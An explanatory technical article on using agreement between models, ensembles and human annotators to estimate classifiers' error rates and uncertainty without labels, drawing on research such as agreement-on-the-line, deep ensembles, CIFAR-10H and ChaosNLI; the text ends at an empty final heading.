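The equality holds on average over a dataset and does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. In the example, two runs agree on "cat" 64% of the time, and are right in 80% of those cases. They agree on "dog" 4% of the time, and are right in only 20% of those cases.

For questions with two possible answers, we can work out how many errors the runs must share. Two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If both have an error rate of p, then

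disagreement = 2p − 2 × P(both err)

This equals p only if P(both err) is p/2, so half of each run's mistakes must be on questions the other run also gets wrong. With an error rate of 20%, the runs would disagree on 20% of questions, agree on the right answer on 70% and agree on the wrong one on 10%. When they agree, they would be right 87.5% of the time, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.375. With more than two classes, both runs can be wrong but give different answers. For the disagreement rate to equal the error rate, at least half of each run's mistakes must then be on questions the other run also gets wrong, but the two runs can give the same wrong answer on at most half.

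Disagreement is therefore better for estimating a network's accuracy on a new set of images than for finding its individual mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) attempted both with one method in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*. They trained an ensemble to check a given network and flagged the items on which the ensemble's majority answer differed from the network's. They then retrained the ensemble, using its own majority answers as provisional labels for the flagged items, and repeated the process for five rounds. They estimated the network's accuracy as the share of items left unflagged.

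On Amazon product reviews, the best version of the method estimated accuracy to within 1.8 percentage points on average, but its F1 score for finding the individual errors was only 0.43. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real errors with the share of real errors that get flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1.) On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the same version was off by a similar 2.2 points, but its F1 was 0.87. An accurate estimate of the error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method locates the errors.

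Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, check a single answer from a language model by passing it through a second model and measuring how improbable the answer is under that model. The second model does not have to generate its own answer. The method aims to catch errors that the first model makes with confidence, which its own uncertainty does not reveal.

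### The calibration objection

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) points out that using the theorem in practice is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new dataset, a user must know that the runs are calibrated on that dataset. Checking this requires the true labels, and a user who has those can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

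Runs that are calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, measuring calibration on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same ten classes from another source. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Assuming that calibration will carry over is therefore least safe when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs a reliable estimate.

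Kirsch and Gal also gave a shorter proof of the theorem, which shows that it does not depend on separate training runs. It applies to any model that assigns probabilities to answers, including one model sampled repeatedly. The hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time on four fifths of yes/no questions and 10% of the time on the rest does not meet the theorem's condition of calibration, because an answer that makes up 90% of its draws is right only 80% of the time. Two draws from it disagree 18% of the time on both kinds of question, but its error rate is 26%.

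However, the estimates in Kirsch and Gal's experiment did not worsen along with calibration. As they included images with more disagreement, the gap between disagreement and error leveled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues had proved that the gap cannot exceed a certain measure of calibration error, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments that limit was three to four times the actual gap. The objection therefore weakens the theorem's guarantee more than the observation that disagreement tracks error. Disagreement can estimate error well when calibration is poor, but a user cannot predict from the theorem when it will.

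Chen and colleagues showed why calibration is not strictly necessary. For two models and two possible answers, their result simplifies to

accuracy of the first − agreement = error rate of the second − 2 × P(both err)

Agreement therefore equals the first model's accuracy whenever the first model is also wrong on exactly half of the second model's errors, for whatever reason. They illustrate this with four items:

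| Item | True label | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − |
| 2 | − | + | + |
| 3 | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − |

The first model is right on items 1 and 4, so its accuracy is 50%. The models agree on items 1 and 2, so their agreement is also 50%. The estimate is exact even though the second model is badly calibrated. It always answers with full confidence but is right only half the time. The models also agree on a wrong answer for item 2.

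### Estimating accuracy from independent errors

Older methods for estimating accuracy without an answer key rely on independent errors instead of calibration. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates when several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the true condition. It starts with the majority opinion as a provisional answer and estimates each doctor's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to weight the opinions and revise the answer, and keeps re-estimating the rates and revising the answer until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that doctors' errors are independent of one another among patients with the same true condition.

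In 2014 Emmanouil Platanios, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell used the rates at which classifiers agree. Suppose that two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ answer yes/no questions and that their errors are independent. Their agreement rate a₁₂ then satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Adding a third model gives three equations in three unknown error rates, whereas two models give only one equation in two unknowns. Suppose the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64, so the first model's error rate is 10%. The same steps give 20% for the second model and 30% for the third.

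The equations have a second solution, with error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, so we must also assume that the models do better than chance. A later method by Ariel Jaffe and colleagues depends on the same two assumptions, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line*.

Correlated errors make the estimated error rates far too low. If three models each have an error rate of 20% and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, every pair agrees on 84% of questions. The equations then give an error rate of about 9%. The method also works poorly on runs of the same network. If the runs disagree at a rate equal to their true error rate of 20%, the equations give 11%. Platanios and his co-authors also developed a version with weaker assumptions about how errors depend on each other. In later work, Platanios and others used logical constraints between classes, which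 can reveal some errors when a model contradicts itself.

### Agreement on unfamiliar data

A user may have correct answers for familiar data but not for unfamiliar data, such as satellite photographs from a later year. Jiang and colleagues tried their method on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks that were first trained on a large general collection of photographs, disagreement roughly equaled error in all but three combinations of training and test style: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

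Baek and colleagues found a more flexible relationship, agreement-on-the-line. Earlier research had shown that if one plots many models by their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues plotted pairs of neural networks by their agreement on the same two datasets. When the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines were nearly the same. This makes it possible to estimate a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data:

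1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the unfamiliar data.
2. Convert the percentages to a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fit a line to them.
3. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert a network's known accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the unfamiliar data.

For one set of satellite photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A network with 60% accuracy on familiar photographs has a probit score of 0.253. The line converts this score to 0.121, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54.8%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%.

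Baek and colleagues used at least 150 networks for most datasets. The table compares a refined version of their method with the simpler rule of using agreement itself to estimate accuracy. R² measures how closely the pairs follow the agreement line and is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Unfamiliar data | R² of agreement line | Average error using the line | Average error using agreement itself |
|---|---|---|---|
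| New photographs, collected like CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.11 points | 5.98 points |
| New photographs, collected like ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.06 points | 6.70 points |
| Satellite photographs | 0.995 | 1.30 points | 8.99 points |
| Cancer tissue from other hospitals | 0.226 | 5.47 points | 6.79 points |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.424 | 4.95 points | 7.35 points |

The method works with uncalibrated networks and with networks of different designs. Users can also check its reliability without labels, since they should distrust the estimate if the agreements do not lie close to a line, as with the tissue and wildlife images. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run can replace the many separate networks. Estimates from these copies were off by 2.2 points on the photographs collected like CIFAR-10 and by 3.6 points on those collected like ImageNet.

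But the match between the two lines has only been observed, not proven, and it appears only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, the agreements may lie on a line, but not the same one as the accuracies. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that neither kind of line appears for every change in the data.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the method much more widely, alongside nine others, on 29 unfamiliar datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it compared the estimated ranking of the models with their true ranking. The agreement method had a rank correlation above 0.7, the paper's threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. The correlation was 0.996 for the photographs collected like ImageNet but −0.64 for the cancer tissue, where the models estimated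 to be better tended to be worse.

The method also failed on all three datasets in which a misleading cue had worked during training. In one, most of the blond people in the training photographs were women and most of the men had dark hair. Networks trained on these photographs confidently classified blond men as not blond, and when the test photographs showed only blond men, the rank correlation was 0.16. Networks that have learned the same misleading cue often agree on a wrong answer. When Yu and colleagues instead divided the PACS images by the kind of object shown, which did not introduce such a cue, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.92.

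### Recent tests with language models

Researchers have also tested the idea on language models, though by comparing different models rather than two training runs of the same one. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Across the settings, the rank correlation between the models' agreement rate and their accuracy was 0.98. A researcher could therefore use agreement to judge whether the task is feasible for a new population before paying anyone to label names. However, the correlation is based on only eight settings, and it doesn't show which names the models got wrong.

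*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well models that can interpret images could tell which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Across eight combinations of model and settings, accuracy had a correlation of 0.998 with how often the model matched the majority answer of the whole pool. One combination matched the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while another matched it on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%. Each model's own answers counted towards the majority, which makes a match slightly more likely.

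The result depends on the majority usually being correct. The models shared a tendency to answer "right", and on one chart every symbol pointed right. Their agreement was correct on that chart, but the same tendency could have led them to agree on "right" even if the symbols had pointed elsewhere.

Some estimates are less vulnerable to a bias that models share. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined language models that simulate how people in different countries answer surveys. Disagreement between models had an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying bad estimates of how common an answer was, but 0.88 for bad estimates of the difference between two populations. If every model overstates support for a policy by 20 points in both countries, the models agree on the wrong level for each country, but subtracting one level from the other cancels the bias.

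Real answers from a few countries can reveal such a bias. The researchers used answers from seven countries to estimate the bias for each question, then subtracted it from the estimates for other countries. This reduced the average error in the levels from 0.194 to 0.129. As a control, they subtracted biases taken from unrelated questions, and the error rose to 0.246.

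## Deep ensembles on familiar and unfamiliar data

An image classifier normally gives a probability to every class it has learned, such as 98% for "cat" and 2% for "dog". Its answer is the most probable class, and its *confidence* is the probability of that class. A *deep ensemble* averages the probabilities from several such networks trained separately for the same task, so its probability for each answer reflects how much the networks agree.

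Mattei, in *Ensembles in machine learning*, traces ensembles of neural networks back to 1990. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using them to measure uncertainty. Their basic recipe has three steps:

1. Take several copies of one network design, usually five, and give each copy different random starting weights.
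2. Train every copy on all the training examples, in a different random order. The training score must be one that a network can maximize only by giving accurate probabilities. The logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which most classifiers use anyway, has this property.
3. For each new example, average the probabilities that the copies give to each class.

An older method trains each network on its own random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with this method than with different starting weights alone.

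The ensemble's confidence should fall on unfamiliar data. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier shown a picture of a shoe. The classifier has to label the shoe as a digit, and nothing in its training determines which one. Suppose five networks each give 99% to a single digit, but two choose "2" and the others choose "3", "7" and "8". The average for "2" is then about 40%. On a clearly written 2, all five would choose "2" and the average would stay at 99%. The method therefore works only if the networks tend to make different errors.

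### Voting and temperature scaling

Counting votes is simpler than averaging but ignores how confident each network is. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, with the rest going to "dog". "Cat" wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is only 0.40, so averaging gives "dog". *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) compares both rules on CIFAR-10 photographs. With residual networks trained from different starting weights, voting was right 77.5% of the time and averaging 78.2%. With a much simpler kind of network, the figures were 52.1% and 53.8%.

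*Temperature scaling* corrects the confidence of a single network. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the conversion:

probability of class k = e^(zₖ/T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 4 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains, the user chooses the T that gives the true labels in a set of labeled examples the highest probability overall (the lowest average negative log probability). Changing T does not change which class is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

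*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had become worse calibrated as they became more accurate, and that temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number T, was often the most effective remedy. T reflects how overconfident the network was on the examples used to choose it. If those examples were all digits, the network applies the same correction to an image of a shoe. An ensemble's correction varies with the input, because its confidence falls further when its members disagree more.

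### Two sources of uncertainty

An average of 50% can arise in different ways, which we can separate using entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is 0 bits when one class has a probability of 100%, about 0.08 bits for a 99/1 split and 1 bit for a 50/50 split. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction is its *total uncertainty*, which has two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

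The disagreement is the total minus the members' average entropy. Papers usually call it mutual information. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The table shows three ensembles with two members each.

| First member | Second member | Average | Total uncertainty | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
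| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first two ensembles make the same prediction for different reasons. When both members give 50/50, the example itself may be ambiguous, like a very blurred photograph, and further training might not help. When the members are confident in opposite answers, the training examples did not determine the answer, and more examples might. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same contrast and proposes calibrating the two kinds separately.

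*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) measures the disagreement among five networks that estimate whether a thyroid nodule is malignant. It tests whether high disagreement can identify the scans that should not be triaged automatically without review.

The third ensemble in the table has almost no uncertainty of either kind, yet both members may be wrong. Low disagreement shows only that these particular networks learned to give similar answers. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that disagreement in a deep ensemble comes entirely from randomness in training, so it doesn't include how much the networks would have differed if they had been trained on different examples. This fits the earlier finding that two runs disagree less when they share their training images. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*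 (2026) likewise does not claim that the disagreement between its networks is a calibrated probability of error.

### Early tests and increasing shift

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of up to ten networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network was wrong on 22.2% of the images, five together on 19.1% and ten on 18.7%. Five networks therefore gave almost nine tenths of the improvement that ten did.

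They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, so every answer was wrong. The entropy of the average prediction rose as they added networks, as it should. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. This resemblance led them to the same wrong answer, so averaging their predictions could do little to lower the confidence.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles to temperature scaling on increasingly unfamiliar photographs. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The table shows quartiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the resulting 80 versions of each dataset.

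| Photographs | Point in the range | One network | One network with temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

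Temperature scaling was at least competitive with the ensemble when the calibration errors were small, and on CIFAR-10 it beat the ensemble at the lower quartile. Its advantage disappeared under heavier distortion. A temperature that suits clear photographs is too low for badly distorted ones, because the network makes many more mistakes on them. The ensemble's calibration also worsened, but by less. Ensembles can improve calibration much more than accuracy, which fits Mattei's summary that they are more impressive on measures that take uncertainty into account.

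The advantage did not extend to every kind of data. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to predict whether people would click on an advertisement, then replaced some of the information about each case with random values. The median calibration error was 0.097 for a single network, 0.100 for an ensemble and 0.113 with temperature scaling, so the ensemble did not improve calibration and temperature scaling made it worse. The ensemble did rank likely clicks above unlikely ones better than the other methods at most levels of shift.

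In one experiment, networks learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA sequences, and the test added sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles clearly outperformed the other methods, but fewer than 65% of their answers with a confidence of at least 90% were right.

### Ensembles and larger networks

Five networks take five times as much computation as one, so a researcher could instead train a single larger network. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated on moderately to heavily distorted images, which suggested that the ensemble's advantage did not come just from its size.

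Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar data. In one comparison, they tested an ensemble of four residual networks and a single wider network. They scored both with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The two scores were nearly identical, at about 0.084 on familiar CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.210 on new ones collected in a similar way.

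They also improved predictions for much the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much better each of them did than one small network on every image. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on the familiar photographs and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as expected between two ensembles that perform equally well.

A second test covered many more models. As the previous section described, a network's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues fitted one line relating the two accuracies for single networks and another for ensembles, using 137 existing CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, along with ensembles of their own. The coefficients of the two lines differed by at most 1%. An ensemble did better on unfamiliar data than its own members, but no better than a single network with the same accuracy on familiar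 data. This was also true of ensembles that combined networks of different designs.

These results are compatible with the experiment with wider networks, because doubling the number of filters does not guarantee that one network will match an ensemble on familiar data. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one that does can be difficult. An ensemble is still a dependable way to get better probabilities, but their results call into question the idea that disagreement provides a warning that no single network could give.

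Abe and colleagues tested that idea with 13 ensembles of five networks each. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images, as earlier researchers had found, but the individual networks were also more uncertain. When they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the disagreement was nearly the same. The differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. For these ensembles, unfamiliarity did not raise disagreement beyond what the members' uncertainty would predict.

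The algebra of the Brier score shows what disagreement does measure. If we express it as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, then for any true label

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = disagreement

When two members predict 99/1 and 1/99, one scores 0.0002 and the other 1.9602 whichever class is correct, for an average of 0.9802. The ensemble's 50/50 prediction scores 0.5. The improvement is 0.4802, which is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves on the members' average score, and it can be calculated without knowing the answer. It does not measure the error that remains, since members that agree perfectly on a wrong label gain nothing from averaging and are still wrong.

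More recent evidence is mixed. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that disagreement in a deep ensemble was 3.2 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. That ratio alone does not conflict with Abe and colleagues, because it is not adjusted for the members' own uncertainty. But disagreement was also more informative than total uncertainty for recognizing unfamiliar images, which is some evidence that separating out disagreement is useful, at least for that task. Recognizing unfamiliar images differs from recognizing wrong answers, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

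### Agreement on a wrong label

To measure shared errors directly, Hepburn and colleagues check whether both networks in a pair gave the same wrong label, for every pair and every test image. The *average wrong agreement* is the share of these comparisons in which they did. Suppose five networks label a photograph of a dog, three as "cat", one as "horse" and one as "dog". Three of the ten pairs agree on "cat", so the average wrong agreement for that photograph is 0.3.

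One experiment compared two ways of building an ensemble of residual networks. In the first, each network had different starting weights. In the second, two networks started from the same weights but trained on different halves of the data, and mixing their weights in varying proportions produced the other members. The second method saves training time, but its members are more alike.

| Members | Both wrong, same label | Both wrong, different labels | Accuracy of the ensemble |
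|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |
| Mixed from two networks | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

When two of the mixed networks were both wrong, they gave the same label 81% of the time. For networks with different starting weights, the figure was 56%, still far above the 11% expected if two networks chose independently and at random among the nine wrong labels. Different starting weights therefore remove only some of the shared errors. The rest presumably come from what the networks still have in common, including their design and the images.

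For some kinds of network, different starting weights produce little disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of networks that process linked data, each with independent starting weights. The members converged to very similar predictions, so disagreement made up only a small part of the total uncertainty. When the data shifted and errors grew, the members still agreed, so disagreement gave almost no warning, and the ensemble improved the logarithmic score of its probabilities by less than 3%.

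### A classifier that agrees with itself

One network can also produce a series of answers to compare. Marcu, Costea and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure*, studied programs that could help a robot interpret a distant person's movements. The input is the position of 17 points on the body over about two seconds of video, and the output is a message such as "come to me" or "go away". Eight of the models they tested also predict how the person will move next, which allows a test of self-agreement:

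1. The model labels the observed movement and predicts the next 30 frames.
2. It adds its prediction to the observed movement and labels the new sequence.
3. It repeats this until it has given ten labels.
4. The score is the share of the ten labels that match the most common one.

Marcu and colleagues sorted the clips in each of five datasets by this score and divided them into five equal groups. On four datasets, the most consistent group had the highest accuracy, roughly 65% to 100% depending on the model and dataset. On the team's own recordings of people, the strongest models were right on 85% to 93% of the most consistent clips. On realistic videos made by an AI system, however, two of the eight models showed little improvement from the least to the most consistent clips.

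On the fifth dataset, self-agreement had no reliable connection with accuracy. The models could give a clip the same label again and again, but accuracy stayed close to the 12% expected by chance, even for the most consistent clips. The researchers had included this dataset as a negative control, expecting the models to fail. Its eight labels describe how assertive and warm a person is in conversation, which depends largely on the face and on small details of behavior that the 17 points do not capture.

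The procedure helps explain how this can happen, because later answers can repeat the first mistake instead of checking it. Suppose a model mistakes "come to me" for "go away". It may then predict the movements of someone waving a person off. When it labels those movements "go away", the label matches the prediction but is still wrong for the real person.

Marcu and colleagues express this limit in a formula. Let r be how many times more strongly the model favors the correct label over its main rival when classifying a movement, and let g be the same ratio when it generates one. After n matching labels,

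P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/rⁿ + 1/(rg))

If r and g are both 3, the probability is 69% after one matching label and 87% after three, but it never exceeds 90%. If both are 1.1, the limit is 55%. The term 1/rⁿ shrinks as matching labels accumulate, but 1/(rg) stays constant because it represents an early mistake that the model carries forward.

The formula explains why repetition stops helping, but it does not predict the accuracy on the fifth dataset. It allows for only one rival label, so its limit cannot fall below 50%. That dataset has eight labels with no sharp boundaries between them, so a model can be wrong in many ways, and the models were right only about 12% of the time.

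The scores are also hard to compare between models. In Marcu and colleagues' results for four models on three datasets, the highest average self-agreement was 0.82, for a model that was right only 64% of the time. Another model averaged 0.62 on a different dataset but was right 98% of the time. Self-agreement could help rank clips for one model on one dataset, but a score of 0.8 did not correspond to a fixed accuracy. A user needs at least some labeled examples to find out whether self-agreement is informative for a new task.

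### Comparing spread with error in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can routinely check whether forecasts that agree are also more accurate, because they soon find out what the weather was. They run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions, because measurements of the current weather are incomplete. The *spread* of this ensemble is the standard deviation of its forecasts around their average, so it is small when the forecasts for tomorrow's temperature are close together. The next day, forecasters can compare the spread with the difference between the average forecast and the measured temperature.

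The *spread-skill ratio* compares the two over many forecasts:

spread-skill ratio = √(average variance of the members) ÷ √(average squared error of the ensemble's average)

A ratio near 1 means the spread is about as large as the errors. Below 1, the members agree too closely for how wrong they are, and above 1, they are more spread out than the errors justify.

A reliable ensemble should have a ratio near 1 because the real temperature behaves like one more member. The theorem that disagreement equals error uses the same idea. If the members and the real temperature all vary independently around the same center with variance σ², the expected squared error of an average of M members is σ² + σ²/M. The first term comes from the real temperature and the second from the average. This makes the ratio slightly below 1 even for a perfect ensemble. It is about 0.91 with five members and 0.99 with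 50, so users of small ensembles should correct for ensemble size.

A shared error lowers the ratio of spread to error. Suppose a large ensemble has a spread of 1.5 degrees, which matches the unpredictable part of the weather, but every member is also 2 degrees too warm. The typical error is then √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 degrees, and the ratio is 0.6. The 2-degree bias shows up in a record of past errors but not in the members' agreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes the same danger for networks that replace engineering simulations. If the members reach highly correlated solutions, their spread is narrow even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

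The spread of the members' predictions can also understate uncertainty because it omits random variation in the quantity they are predicting. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of five networks trained only to predict a number was a poor measure of uncertainty. They had each network predict a variance as well. If one network predicts 18 degrees, another predicts 22 and each gives a variance of 1, the combined variance is 5, the sum of 1 for the members' average uncertainty and 4 for their disagreement. Uncertainty about classes splits the same way.

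*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) brought a similar comparison to machine learning. It evaluated models on weather data that differed from their training data, using the ratio of error to predicted spread and two other measures. A ratio calculated on familiar data may not hold after such a shift, for the same reason that a temperature chosen on clear photographs fails on distorted ones.

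Even a ratio of exactly 1 does not show that the spread can distinguish safe forecasts from risky ones. An ensemble could have that ratio and the same spread every day, even though its errors were small on some days and large on others. A forecaster can check for this by sorting past forecasts by spread and seeing whether the errors were larger when the members disagreed more.

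## Classifiers faced with fuzzy classes

A temperature forecast can be checked against a measurement, but people may never settle whether a parachute is a vehicle. A conflict between two models over that question is therefore harder to interpret than one over whether a chair is furniture, where one model must be wrong. About half of people would call a parachute a vehicle, so models that disagree about it may only be reflecting that split, and models that agree may have learned the same convention.

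To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know which items people disagree about. Most datasets give each item a single official label, which hides any disagreement. Two datasets have enough labels per item to show it.

### Fifty labels per image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected new labels for the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognize. The researchers paid 2,571 people to sort 200 photographs each into the ten classes, and discarded the work of 14 who did badly on obvious images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 labels, about 51 per photograph.

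People disagreed very little about most of the photographs. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) found only 886 with an entropy of at least 0.25, which four dissenters out of 51 are enough to produce. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows a few other photographs whose official label contradicts the human vote and seems to be a mistake. A model that gives the right answer for one of these is marked wrong.

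*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the human votes with the answers of eight image classifiers. The classifiers were unanimous on 83.5% of the photographs and the people on only 35.7%. Group size alone could produce almost all of this gap, because eight voters are much more likely to be unanimous than 51. If every vote independently had a 2% chance of differing from the usual answer, eight voters would be unanimous on 85% of photographs and 51 voters on 36%.

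Careless clicks do not explain all of the disagreement among people, however. When people disagreed, their second most common answer was usually a related animal, such as a horse for a deer or a dog for a cat. If eight classifiers all answer "cat" for one of these photographs, their agreement hides a real disagreement among people.

Classifiers trained in the usual way give little sign of such divisions. Peterson and colleagues scored classifiers by the average negative log probability they gave to a set of labels, so lower scores are better. One network scored 0.12 on the official labels but 0.54 on the human votes. Further training on the official labels only reduced its score on the human votes to 0.51, whereas training on the votes reduced it to 0.28. Networks trained on the votes were also much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

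Training on votes also changes what separate training runs agree about. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) trained each network six times on a similar dataset. When the networks learned from the full human votes, they consistently had low confidence across runs on photographs that people disagreed about. When the networks learned only the majority label, this match with human uncertainty largely disappeared.

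Human votes can also help to distinguish photographs that are truly ambiguous from unusual ones that a model has learned poorly. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) used half of CIFAR-10H to calibrate a model's estimates of ambiguity, which then helped to make this distinction on the other half.

### One hundred labels per sentence pair

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) did the same for language. In two of its three tasks, a person reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the third, the person chooses which of two events better explains how a short story ends. The dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples.

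For the first two tasks, the researchers chose only examples from the SNLI and MNLI collections on which the five original annotators had split three to two, so they could not use agreement to check whether their workers were paying attention. Instead, they gave each worker some very easy examples, first as an entrance test and later hidden among the real ones, and removed workers who got too many wrong.

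The extra labels changed the majority for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. In one example, three of the five original annotators had decided that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". Annotators stayed divided on other examples. When a context described a person gliding with a huge parachute, 50 people accepted that the person was "falling to safety" and 50 chose "neither".

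Nie and colleagues tested nine language models against the new majority answers. The models were right on about 90% of the examples with the most human agreement and about 50% of those with the least. Most of the mistakes the models shared were on disputed examples.

Some of these mistakes may not be failures of understanding. If 100 people split 51 to 49, a model that chooses the less popular answer is wrong by the majority standard but agrees with 49 of them. If two models choose that answer, they count as sharing an error, so disputed labels can make models' errors look more correlated. The majority answer also isn't completely stable. When another hundred people labeled 200 examples from each collection, their majority matched the first one on 94% of the SNLI examples and 86% of the MNLI examples.

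Even where no answer is clearly right, a model could still predict how people would divide. The table shows how far various predictions are from the human votes, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for completely different ones.

| Examples | Votes of another hundred people | Closest of the nine models | Equal probability for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
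| SNLI | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| MNLI | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Story explanations | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

A second group of people predicted the votes far better than any model. On the MNLI examples, even the best model did no better than giving every answer the same probability. More accurate models did not reliably predict the votes better, so these models' probabilities were a poor guide to whether an example was borderline.

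### A classifier that can answer "I don't know"

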